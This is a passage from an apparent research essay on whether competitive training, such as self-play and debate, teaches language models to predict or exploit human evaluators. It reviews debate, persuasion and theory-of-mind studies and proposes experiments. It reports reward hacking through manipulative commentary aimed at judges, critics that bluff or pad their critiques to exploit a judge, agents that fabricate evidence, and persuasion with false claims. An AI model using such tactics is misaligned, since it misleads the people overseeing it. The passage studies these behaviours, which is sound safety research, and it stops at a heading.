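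However, the experiment leaves out much of opponent modeling. The documents supplied the forecast, so the model only had to act on it. In the hide-and-seek experiments, GPT-5.4 was much better at using a correct belief about its opponent than at inferring one. The grader was also an automated process with a fixed preference, and a model can represent "the grader rewards finished tasks" without representing what a person knows, suspects or has time to check. Højmark and colleagues add that a model may reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training but rely on simpler habits in ordinary conversation.

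The o3 versions also became more sensitive to graders through training on graded tasks. These results make it more plausible that models act on beliefs about their evaluators, but they aren't evidence that playing against opponents causes this.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train a model on competitive games and then measure how well it predicts or exploits human evaluators. A search of papers from 2025 onward found no such experiment, but the search was not exhaustive, so one may exist.

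Two studies come close to testing this transfer. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that learned to play crewmates in a game like Among Us. They often made up evidence and said whatever would convince the other players to vote out the right impostor. Competition clearly taught these models to win approval with false claims, but their audience was other agents. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) reports training a model to detect and use deception in Werewolf, and emphasizes that these abilities were "specifically developed within the context of social deception games". That describes where the model learned to deceive, but doesn't establish that the skill is limited to those games.

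The missing experiment looks feasible. Researchers could train one copy of a model through self-play and another on arithmetic, then have people judge answers from both under a time limit, as Wen and colleagues did. Suppose about half of the wrong answers fool the evaluators. The researchers would then need roughly 390 wrong answers from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, plus a similar number of correct answers so that evaluators couldn't reject everything. At three minutes per answer, the judging would take about 80 hours, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' whole human study. Asking each copy to predict the verdicts beforehand would take little extra work. Detecting a five-point difference would require about four times as many judgments, and the effect of a few hundred rounds of poker could well be smaller than that.

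## Whether persuasion learned against a model judge works on people

In debate training, two copies of a language model argue in front of a judge, and each gains only what the other loses. This is competitive training, like self-play at poker, except that a model wins by influencing an evaluator. The judge is usually another language model, because people can't read enough debates to supply the reward. Debate is the closest existing test of the argument for transfer, because a skill learned this way only has to carry over from a model judge to a human one, not from a card game to written reports.

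### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models on questions that people can't easily answer. A reviewer who can't check a forty-page analysis can probably check the one figure that an opponent says is wrong. If false claims are easier to attack than true ones, the best way to win is to argue for the truth.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) treats consultancy as a simplified version of human-feedback training, where the evaluator also has no help from an opposing side.

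A debater can win by informing the judge or by exploiting the judge's errors, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose a solver proposes an answer, a critic attacks it, and the judge then approves or rejects it. As before, let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, and let $t$ and $f$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge approves. The solver's reward is the approval rate, and the critic's reward is the remainder:

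$$1-A=1-ct-(1-c)f$$

The solver's incentive to be accurate is still $t-f$. If $t$ is 80% and $f$ is 40%, the incentive is 40 points. A critic who exposes real mistakes might lower $f$ to 15% and $t$ only to 75%, which raises the incentive to 60 points. A critic who bluffs well enough to get nearly everything rejected might lower $t$ to 20% and $f$ to 10%, which reduces the incentive to 10 points. Both critics get more reward than before, even though the second weakens the solver's incentive to be accurate.

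Under this formula, lowering $f$ by a point raises the critic's score by $1-c$ points, and lowering $t$ by a point raises it by $c$. If 90% of the answers are correct, getting correct answers rejected adds nine times as much per point as getting wrong ones rejected. The critic therefore has more reason to mislead the judge as the solver improves.

### Arguing about short stories

Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could read only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each made two speeches, and its reward was the judge's confidence in its side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, partly because the original model sided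 with consultants 72% of the time.

The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against versions saved at other points in training, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated transcripts. The consultant's success rate rose from 36% to 50%. The judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater, but no more accurate with the fully trained consultant.

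Arnesen and colleagues tested whether the persuasion worked on a second judge, GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Across the saved versions, win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The researchers suggest that debaters may have learned generally useful ways to argue, while consultants learned what happened to convince one judge. The speeches fit this explanation. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the initial version did. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that decline was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

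These correlations are easy to overinterpret. They would be perfect even if every gain with the training judge were half as large with GPT-4o. The consultants' success rates also covered a narrower range than the debaters' win rates, which tends to lower a correlation even when the skill transfers equally well. More importantly, both judges were language models from the same company. The training judge's data included human verdicts, which makes transfer to people somewhat more plausible, but no person judged the trained debaters. Having people judge speeches from before and after training on the same questions would test this directly.

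The debaters also don't seem to have won by answering each other. Across the saved versions, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments, and 77% with a debate. So having evidence for both sides accounted for seven of the nine points that debate added. Verdicts were just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech, which left no room for refutation. If answering an opponent gains a debater little, training does little to reward modeling that opponent. Training does reward suiting the judge, but a fixed set of habits could do that because the judge was always the same.

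### Selecting for persuasiveness

Researchers can also make arguments more persuasive without changing a model's weights. In best-of-$N$ selection, a model writes $N$ arguments and keeps the one that scores best with a judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that stronger selection for winning made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Consultants defending wrong answers gained more from this selection than those defending correct ones. Khan and colleagues attribute this to earlier training on human feedback, which had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers and left more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

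Part of the contrast may arise because Khan and colleagues' judge, an unmodified GPT-4-Turbo, was especially likely to agree with consultants. Arnesen and colleagues point out that it agreed with the strongest ones over 90% of the time. If half of those consultants were defending wrong answers, the judge could have been right at most about 60% of the time, even if it accepted every correct answer. Arnesen and colleagues also say that the benefit of selection in debate is ambiguous for the strongest debaters.

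Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, found the same pattern on programming problems. As they selected solutions more strongly for the judge's approval, the judge approved more of them but fewer were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. They tested only ten problems, so the result is better as an illustration than as an estimate.

In both projects, the reward for persuading a judge did more harm when nobody argued back. But selection can only pick from arguments the model already produces, while reinforcement learning can gradually produce arguments the original model would almost never have written, including new ways to exploit a judge.

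### A weaker judge and a trained critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this on competition mathematics with a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the verdicts that people supply in human-feedback training. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model also played a critic under a different prompt. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The judge's weights stayed fixed. The researchers had the correct answers but did not use them to reward either player.

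Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% in a comparison run that rewarded the model directly for correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge's rewards and rewarding correct answers directly.

After the peak, the baseline solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts tracked correctness less and less. The solver had learned to add manipulative commentary unrelated to the mathematics, and about 90% of its solutions contained it by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable much longer, the solver's accuracy held up, and it did not develop the same manipulative habits, though it still took mathematical shortcuts.

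In this experiment, competitive training made a model exploit its evaluator less, which counts against any version of the transfer argument in which competition always makes a model more exploitative.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The two-point difference in peak accuracy comes from four debate runs with varying settings and three baseline runs. Debate training also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning alone could delay reward hacking, so a baseline slowed by the same amount would be a useful comparison.

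Competition alone doesn't explain the benefit either. Kenton and colleagues also had the judge compare two solutions and rewarded only the one it preferred. This setup was zero-sum but had no critic, and the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. In preliminary experiments, debate against a critic with fixed weights did no better than the baseline. The benefit seems to come from an opponent that looks for errors and improves along with the solver.

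Kenton and colleagues also compared rewards on training problems with rewards on new ones. The gap was much smaller when the judge supplied the reward than when the reward was for correct answers. They infer that learning to convince a judge generalizes more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem while each problem needs its own mathematics. This shows transfer to new problems with the same judge, but a person may have different weaknesses.

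In a further experiment, the researchers trained a critic using the correct answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded a critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. So learning whether a solution is right was much easier than learning what would persuade this judge of it. They suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn or its verdicts too noisy. Training a model against a judge does not guarantee that the model learns to predict how the judge will respond.

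### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate adds a second player that can exploit the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, the critic's responses grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored longer text. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this. The researchers think debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

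Instructions to be honest did not help much. The usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and treated misleading the judge as a failure. The critic often conceded early in training, but rarely did by the end. A prompt that just asked for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behavior.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with less encouraging results. They trained Qwen3-30B, a midsize open model, to propose and criticize solutions to easier mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose to a level between those from consultancy and from rewarding correct answers. But in the longer version of the debate, where the critic spoke last, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions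 after about 50 updates. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. With a judge as capable as the debaters, this happened more slowly and to a lesser extent.

Wells and colleagues' solver kept improving even though the judge had become less reliable. This is possible because the solver's incentive depends on the difference between the judge's approval rates for correct solutions ($t$) and wrong ones ($f$), not on how high those rates are. If the judge approves 12% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones, the solver still gains by being right.

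The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain why the critic did more damage in one of them. Kenton and colleagues emphasize that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, and suggest that this is why its developers limited how long it could reason. The payoff formula supports this explanation, since a critic facing mostly correct solutions gains more by getting those rejected. Wells and colleagues attribute the damage to the rules, under which the critic always gained from a rejection and had the last word. Their plots come from a single random seed, and they had spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for consultancy, so even the gain in accuracy needs to be replicated.

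Kenton and colleagues' other results suggest that the judge's strength also matters. When they stopped their judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to fewer than 50 words, the critic turned to bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable, even though the critic still bluffed and the solver attacked the critic in emphatic, accusatory language. A human reviewer with twenty minutes may be more like this weakened judge than the original one.

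### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The study had 507 participants across five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The table compares this with consultancy and with three model judges that received no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

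| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72% | 48% |

The gain for people is statistically significant (p = 0.028) but less impressive than it looks. The percentages match a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The group started below chance, so unsure people guessing again would have moved it toward 50%. The final accuracy of 57.6% is only about one and a half standard errors above 50%. It is about nine points above the final accuracy with consultancy, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups this small.

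Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Gemma-3-4B got significantly worse, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined by an amount that could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for these mixed results. They tested five pairs of debaters and judges on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three pairs, where the share of wrong answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and the share of correct answers it rejected hardly rose. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them.

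Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But their explanation would account for some of the difference between people and models in the table, because a judge that starts out right 85% of the time can gain less from a debater than one that starts at 41%.

The comparison shows that the same debates can help one judge and mislead another, so a model judge's verdict is a poor substitute for a person's. But because Carro and colleagues gave their debaters instructions and did not train them to win, the experiment can't show whether tactics learned against a model judge would work on people.

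### What persuades people

Language models can be very persuasive without debate training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, shifted attitudes by 8.3 points relative to a control conversation. The models shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

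Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. After talking to one or the other, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the model raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can supply. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the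 number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were largely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up.

This form of persuasion requires little knowledge of what a particular person believes. In the attitude experiments, the researchers told every model to persuade by providing information, and the models had a significant advantage in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. The effects on attitudes faded from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points at a follow-up five to ten months later. That fading would do little to protect a reviewer's score, because she submits it the same day.

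These participants, though, were giving opinions on policies rather than evaluating work that could be right or wrong, and nobody paid them to catch mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't train the models to persuade, so we can't tell from their results what optimizing against a judge would add.

An earlier project led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), comes closer to answering that. The researchers used 56,283 conversations about 707 political issues to train a reward model that predicted how much each turn would change a person's belief. They also trained models to imitate some of the most persuasive earlier conversations, and tried combining the two methods. They report that this kind of training can substantially increase persuasiveness.

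To the extent that the reward model contributed, persuasion optimized against a model judge works on people, at least when the judge has learned from how people's beliefs change. But the training involved no opponent, and the reward model learned about people from human data, much as the anchor policy in Diplomacy did. A model trained against a debate judge that has never seen human verdicts would learn less about persuading people.

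### Which tactics should carry over

Tactics that depend on evidence are the most likely to work on people. In Arnesen and colleagues' short-story debates, the debaters learned to quote the story more, and their success carried over to a judge they hadn't trained with. People also respond to checkable claims, but they respond about as strongly to false ones as to true ones, so a model could learn to persuade them with what only looks like evidence. An opponent in the debates could quote the same story in reply, but a reviewer who receives a single report has no opposing account to compare it with.

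Clear writing should also carry over, because a weak judge and a hurried reviewer both need an argument they can follow. However, none of these experiments measured clarity separately. The closest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues, whose critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped. This persuaded the judge and would probably be useful to a person too.

Persuasion that exploits a model judge's biases also works on people who share them. Long critiques persuaded Kenton and colleagues' judge, and large numbers of claims persuaded Hackenburg and colleagues' participants. These biases aren't identical, since the number of claims predicted persuasion of people better than the number of words did, but they are similar enough that a model trained to overwhelm a model judge with detail might well do the same to a person. Earlier evidence on human-feedback training fits this, because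 arguments written for a judge that couldn't see the passage also misled people who had little time to read it.

Emphatic language may work less well on people than its effect on model judges suggests. It swayed the weak judges in both mathematics experiments, but Hackenburg and colleagues' models were more persuasive than their human rivals despite using fewer words that expressed strong conviction.

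Tactics that rely on the quirks of one judge should mostly fail on people. For example, the manipulative commentary in Kenton and colleagues' baseline worked on a model that read text and produced a verdict, but a mathematician who found it in the middle of a proof would probably be suspicious. The consultants' repetitive speeches were less reliable with a second model, and there is no reason to expect them to work better on a person.

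Fitting the judge more closely to people can make both useful and harmful transfer more likely. Such a judge gives a better signal about what people find clear and convincing, but its remaining errors are also more likely to be ones that people make. A model trained against it could therefore become better at both informing and misleading a human reviewer.

A model can learn all of these tactics as habits, without representing what a particular judge believes, so simple measures can counter some of them. A word limit stopped the critic from dominating the model judge, and limits on length and speed removed the AI's advantage over coached human debaters. The reviewer with twenty minutes could, for example, ask for a shorter report.

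## Telling inherited knowledge of people from skill learned in competition

The models that out-persuaded elite debaters had no special training in persuasion, so whatever they knew about it probably came from human text and human feedback. To test the last premise in the argument for transfer, researchers have to separate that inherited knowledge from anything a model learns in competition.

### What models already know about people

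A false-belief task tests whether someone can keep track of another person's belief while knowing it is wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested 11 models on 40 newly written false-belief tasks. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model completes one sentence about what the bag contains and another about what Sam tells a friend she has found. In the three control stories, Sam looks inside first, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her about the popcorn. Each story also has a version with popcorn and chocolate swapped, so a model had to complete 16 sentences correctly to solve one task.

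ChatGPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier research. ChatGPT-3.5-turbo solved 20%, and smaller, older models solved none. The all-or-nothing scoring magnifies these differences. If errors were independent, a model that got 98% of completions right would solve about 75% of the tasks, and one that got 90% right would solve about 20%.

Kosinski suggests that models may pick up this ability as a by-product of learning to predict text, because human writing is full of characters with different beliefs. But ChatGPT-4 had also been trained on human feedback, so its score doesn't show what pretraining achieves alone.

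Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, showed that small changes to the popcorn story could make GPT-3.5 answer wrongly, although it had passed the original. When the bag was transparent, the model gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. The model gave a 99% probability that Mark believed the cat was still in the basket.

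Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average, because a machine that gets 5 × 5 right but 213 × 261 wrong hasn't learned to multiply. Kosinski objected that Ullman had used only two of the 40 tasks, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, attribute many of the failures to missing common sense, such as the inference that someone who sees a transparent bag knows what is in it. Whether a model lacks common sense or theory of mind hardly matters for predicting a reviewer, since either gap would produce the same wrong forecast.

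The criticism improved the tests. In Kosinski's first version, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), a GPT-3 model from January 2022 appeared to solve 70% of the tasks. After he revised the tasks and added the control stories, its successor from November 2022 solved only 20%. ChatGPT-4 handled changes to the popcorn story much like Ullman's. It chose popcorn 88.5% of the time when Sam had looked inside and 99.6% when her cousin had told her.

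### Newer models and harder tests

Results from the past year vary a great deal by model. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o approximated human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do were also often inconsistent with the mental states it inferred. GPT-5, a later model, did nearly perfectly on a false-belief task described in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), assigning almost 100% probability to a character looking where she believed an object was. It showed no sign of the "curse of knowledge", the human tendency to let one's own knowledge bias one's estimate of what others believe.

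A harder test is to have the model create a belief in someone instead of answering questions about it. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models goals such as making one character falsely believe that another is in the break room. The model could move people and objects between rooms, so it had to control what each character saw. In a matching question-and-answer version, the model read a story in which the goals were already met, then answered questions about who believed what. The table gives the share of 440 false-belief tasks that each model passed in each version.

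| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Gemini was the best of the four at answering the questions and the worst at acting. Part of the gap comes from planning, since a model has to meet every goal at once when it acts. But the result also shows that a model can correctly identify what characters believe and still use that information poorly. Further training might improve its actions without teaching it anything new about beliefs.

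GPT-5 was the only model to outperform the 40 people who took the acting test, though its results varied more than theirs between settings such as a hotel and a hospital. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. The characters in the test were also easy to manage, because they went wherever the model sent them and did nothing on their own.

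None of these tests measures how well a model predicts what a reader will approve of. Developers already rely on such predictions when they use a model in place of human raters, but a model that scores well on false-belief tests may still predict approval poorly. It also has to predict a reviewer's mistakes. If the curse of knowledge leads her to think an explanation is clearer than it is, a model that treats her reasoning as perfect will get her verdict wrong.

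Jiang and Wang make a related distinction in their audit. Of the 106 works whose main evaluation they could classify, 25 tested what another agent currently thinks or feels, as false-belief tasks do. Another 32 tested predictions of what followed actions in recorded data. Only nine measured how a real person responded to an action that the system or the experimenter had chosen.

### Acquisition, elicitation and redirection

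If a model predicts reviewers better after competitive training, the cause could be acquisition, elicitation or redirection. In acquisition, training gives the model a skill it lacked, such as inferring from a reviewer's past scores what she is likely to check next. In elicitation, training makes the model use an old skill more often or more reliably. For example, the model might have been able to make that inference before training, but usually answered without doing so. In redirection, training aims an old skill at a new target. A model that was already good at predicting characters in stories might begin predicting its reviewer while it writes a report.

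Leaving competitive games out of training would prevent acquisition, at least from that source, but it would do much less about elicitation.

Elicitation is clearly possible, because models' answers often don't show all their knowledge of minds. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 did badly at recognizing a faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that it had made the right inference but tended not to commit to a conclusion.

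Xie and colleagues found a similar effect in hide-and-seek. They asked GPT-5.4 to write down its opponent's strategy, the opponent's next move and the best reply before choosing a move. Against ToM2, this raised its average score as hider by 9 points per match without any training. The same kind of request lowered Qwen2.5-32B's scores by 27 to 32 points against the program that repeats winning moves, although those runs were less closely matched. A prompt can therefore reveal or hide a skill, so a model's score with one prompt is a poor measure of what the model knew before training.

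Experiments that train models directly on theory-of-mind questions suggest that the skill is hard to acquire. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of such questions. After training on one set, Hi-ToM, the model correctly answered 94% of its fourth-order questions (what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks), up from about 35%, but only 73% of its first-order questions, which should be much easier. On OpenToM, which was not used in training, the trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the original model scored 59.2% when told to reason step by step.

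*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) explains the odd pattern. In Hi-ToM, the right answer is almost always where the object was when the outermost character in the question left the scene. Following that rule gives the right answer to 99% of third- and fourth-order questions without reasoning about nested beliefs. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight datasets they checked, including all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training. The failure to transfer may therefore be due more to the training data than to reinforcement learning.

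When Zhong and colleagues trained the same model on OpenToM, where they found no shortcut, its accuracy on new OpenToM questions rose from 46% to 89%. They also report better results on datasets it hadn't trained on. This training involved no opponent, so a gain in theory of mind after game training doesn't by itself show that competition caused it.

### What each explanation predicts

Three tests can help tell the explanations apart. Few-shot prompting adds a few solved examples to the prompt. Repeated sampling collects many answers to the same question. An internal probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact, such as whether the reviewer will approve, from the network's internal activity. The table shows the expected results if a trained model forecast or used verdicts better than the model it started from.

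| Explanation | Few-shot prompting | Repeated sampling | Internal probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Starting model stays behind | Starting model stays behind even when its forecasts are combined | Probe predicts verdicts well only in the trained model |
| Elicitation | Starting model largely catches up | Good forecasts are already common, and combining them closes much of the gap | Probe predicts verdicts about equally well in both |
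| Redirection | Little gap once both are asked for a forecast | Little gap once both are asked for a forecast | Probe works in both when asked for a forecast, but only in the trained model during ordinary writing |

Each test can mislead. The examples in a few-shot prompt can teach the model something new as well as bring out what it already knows. If they include the reviewer's own verdicts, the starting model may learn her habits from them. Using other people's verdicts instead would avoid most of this problem.

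When there are only two possible verdicts, it also isn't enough to check whether a correct forecast appears among several samples, because five coin flips would include at least one correct forecast 97% of the time. Taking the majority forecast is better. If the starting model had an independent 68% chance of being right on every sample, the majority of five would be right 81% of the time. But if it always got the same 68% of verdicts right and the rest wrong, voting would change nothing. Even then, a different prompt might bring out the missing knowledge, so a failure of repeated sampling is only weak evidence that the skill was learned in competition.

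Probes can miss a change in how a network uses its stored information. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that a model separates a character's belief from reality by how it routes information through a shared internal slot. If verdicts work similarly, elicitation or redirection could change the routing without changing the stored information, and a probe might find no difference.

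### A four-arm experiment

To find out how much competition adds, researchers could make four versions of one model:

- the starting model, with no further training;
- a version with reinforcement learning on single-player tasks;
- a version with cooperative self-play;
- a version with competitive self-play.

Deal or No Deal, a game of bargaining over books, hats and balls, would suit this. One self-play version would train on the game's cooperative payoff, and the other on the payoff that counts only a player's own items. In the single-player task, the model could choose the most valuable set of items that a list of written rules allows. All three trained versions should get the same amount of compute, the same number of weight updates and about the same amount of training text.

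Single-player training shows what reinforcement learning does without another agent. Any further gain from cooperative self-play comes from dealing with another agent, and any additional gain from competitive self-play comes from conflicting interests. Researchers should train each version several times because separate self-play runs can settle on different conventions.

Every model would then predict the choices of four groups: copies of itself, unfamiliar agents, human players and human evaluators. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) states that training populations determine "which opponents an agent learns to handle". The gain should therefore be largest on copies. A gain on unfamiliar agents but not on people would support near transfer and count against the premise that the skill applies to people. If the gain extended to human players but not to evaluators, the model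 might have learned how people bargain without learning how they judge a report.

The evaluators' part could follow an experiment that Jiang and Wang propose for negotiation. They would have a model forecast a person's response to each of two messages, then send one at random. Here, the researchers could prepare two versions of a report, one with a confident but unsupported claim and one without it. All four models would forecast the reviewer's verdict on both versions before she received either.

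Jiang and Wang would compare the model's forecasts with those of two simpler predictors. One uses only the conversation history, and the other uses only each message's average success rate. A model that beats both has combined information about the person with information about the message. In the report experiment, it would have to predict that one reviewer will accept the unsupported claim and another won't.

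All four models can forecast the same verdicts, which keeps the human work manageable. If two models' forecasts differ on 15% of verdicts, about 1,300 verdicts would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in accuracy. At three minutes each, that is 65 hours of judging. This sample would not account for differences between training runs, but further runs can be tested on the same verdicts.

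### An invented result

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose evaluators approve half the time and copies choose between two moves equally often, so guessing is right 50% of the time in both cases. Suppose also that cooperative self-play does no better than single-player training at predicting either.

| Forecast | Starting model | Single-player training | Competitive self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
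| Evaluators' verdicts | 68% | 70% | 73% |
| Moves by copies | 55% | 56% | 80% |

The starting model predicts verdicts 18 points better than guessing, and the competitive model adds another 5 points. Single-player training accounts for 2 of those 5 points, so only 3 are specific to competition. About 78% of the competitive model's 23-point advantage over guessing was therefore inherited, 9% came from training in general and 13% came from competition.

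Competition adds 24 points on copies of the model, eight times as much as it adds on evaluators, so most of what the model learned from competition was about copies.

If cooperative self-play had also reached 73% on verdicts, the 3-point difference would have come from dealing with another agent, and making the games cooperative would not remove it. Few-shot prompting could help distinguish a skill learned in training from knowledge the model already had. If the single-player model also reached 73% after seeing ten verdicts by other evaluators, while the competitive model gained nothing from the same examples, the difference would look like elicitation of existing knowledge.

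The 24-point jump on copies also needs checking, because competitive training changes the copies as well as the model that forecasts them, and it may have made the copies easier to predict. For instance, a copy that always demands the books is easy to forecast. Researchers could test this by having the single-player model forecast the competitive model's moves from the same histories. If it also scored close to 80%, the jump would be weak evidence of better forecasting skill.

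Redirection would not show up in this table, because the researchers ask every model for a forecast. Detecting it requires an ordinary writing task, such as the earlier test in which a note describes the reviewer as a statistician or a skimmer. If competitive training led the model to invent more statistics for the skimmer but did not improve its forecasts, the training would have redirected a skill the model already had.

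### What would still confound the result

Test questions may have leaked into a model's pretraining data. Kosinski's research assistant wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models Kosinski tested had trained on data from before September 2021. He later published the stories, so newer models may well have trained on them. If all four arms start from the same model, a leak won't favor one of them directly. But it can raise starting scores enough to leave little room for improvement, and training may draw out memorized answers that look like a new skill, as may have happened when random rewards improved scores on mathematics problems. Testing on reports and verdicts collected after the model's pretraining data would prevent most of this.

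Longer reasoning is harder to control for. Competitive training may teach a model to write out more reasoning before it answers, which can improve forecasts of almost anything. On OpenToM, Zhong and colleagues' model scored 89% when they trained it to reason first and 79% when they trained it to answer directly. For questions about characters' attitudes, the scores were 76% and 36%, and the untrained model also scored 36%.

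The effect isn't consistent, though. In Xie and colleagues' game, Gemma 4 won 31% of rounds as hider against ToM2 without extended reasoning and 48% with it, but the two runs also differed in other ways. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, won 47% or 48% of rounds at every level of reasoning effort.

Researchers could test each model by having it answer immediately, then by letting it reason up to several fixed limits. If the competitive model's advantage disappeared when both models reasoned for the same length, it would have learned to reason for longer rather than to model people better. Results without a limit would still matter to a reviewer, because the model she deals with will probably not have one.

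Finally, the starting model has already learned about people from human data, and any penalty that keeps a trained model close to it helps preserve that knowledge. In Diplomacy, agents trained with a fixed anchor policy kept what they knew about people, while agents trained by self-play without one gradually lost it. The arms of this experiment could also differ in how much they forget. If single-player training taught the model nothing about evaluators and lowered its score by 3 points through forgetting, while competitive self-play caused neither learning nor forgetting, competition would appear to add 3 points. Comparing both arms with the starting model's score would show that this difference came from forgetting, but the comparison could not separate learning from forgetting if both happened in each arm.

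It would help to use the same penalty in every arm and to measure how far each model moved from its starting point, both on ordinary writing and on the games. The researchers should also repeat the experiment from two starting points, a model with only pretraining and one that also had human-feedback training. If competition improved forecasts of verdicts only in the pretrained-only model, then human-feedback training probably already teaches whatever the games taught about evaluators.

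## How much competitive training adds to human-feedback training

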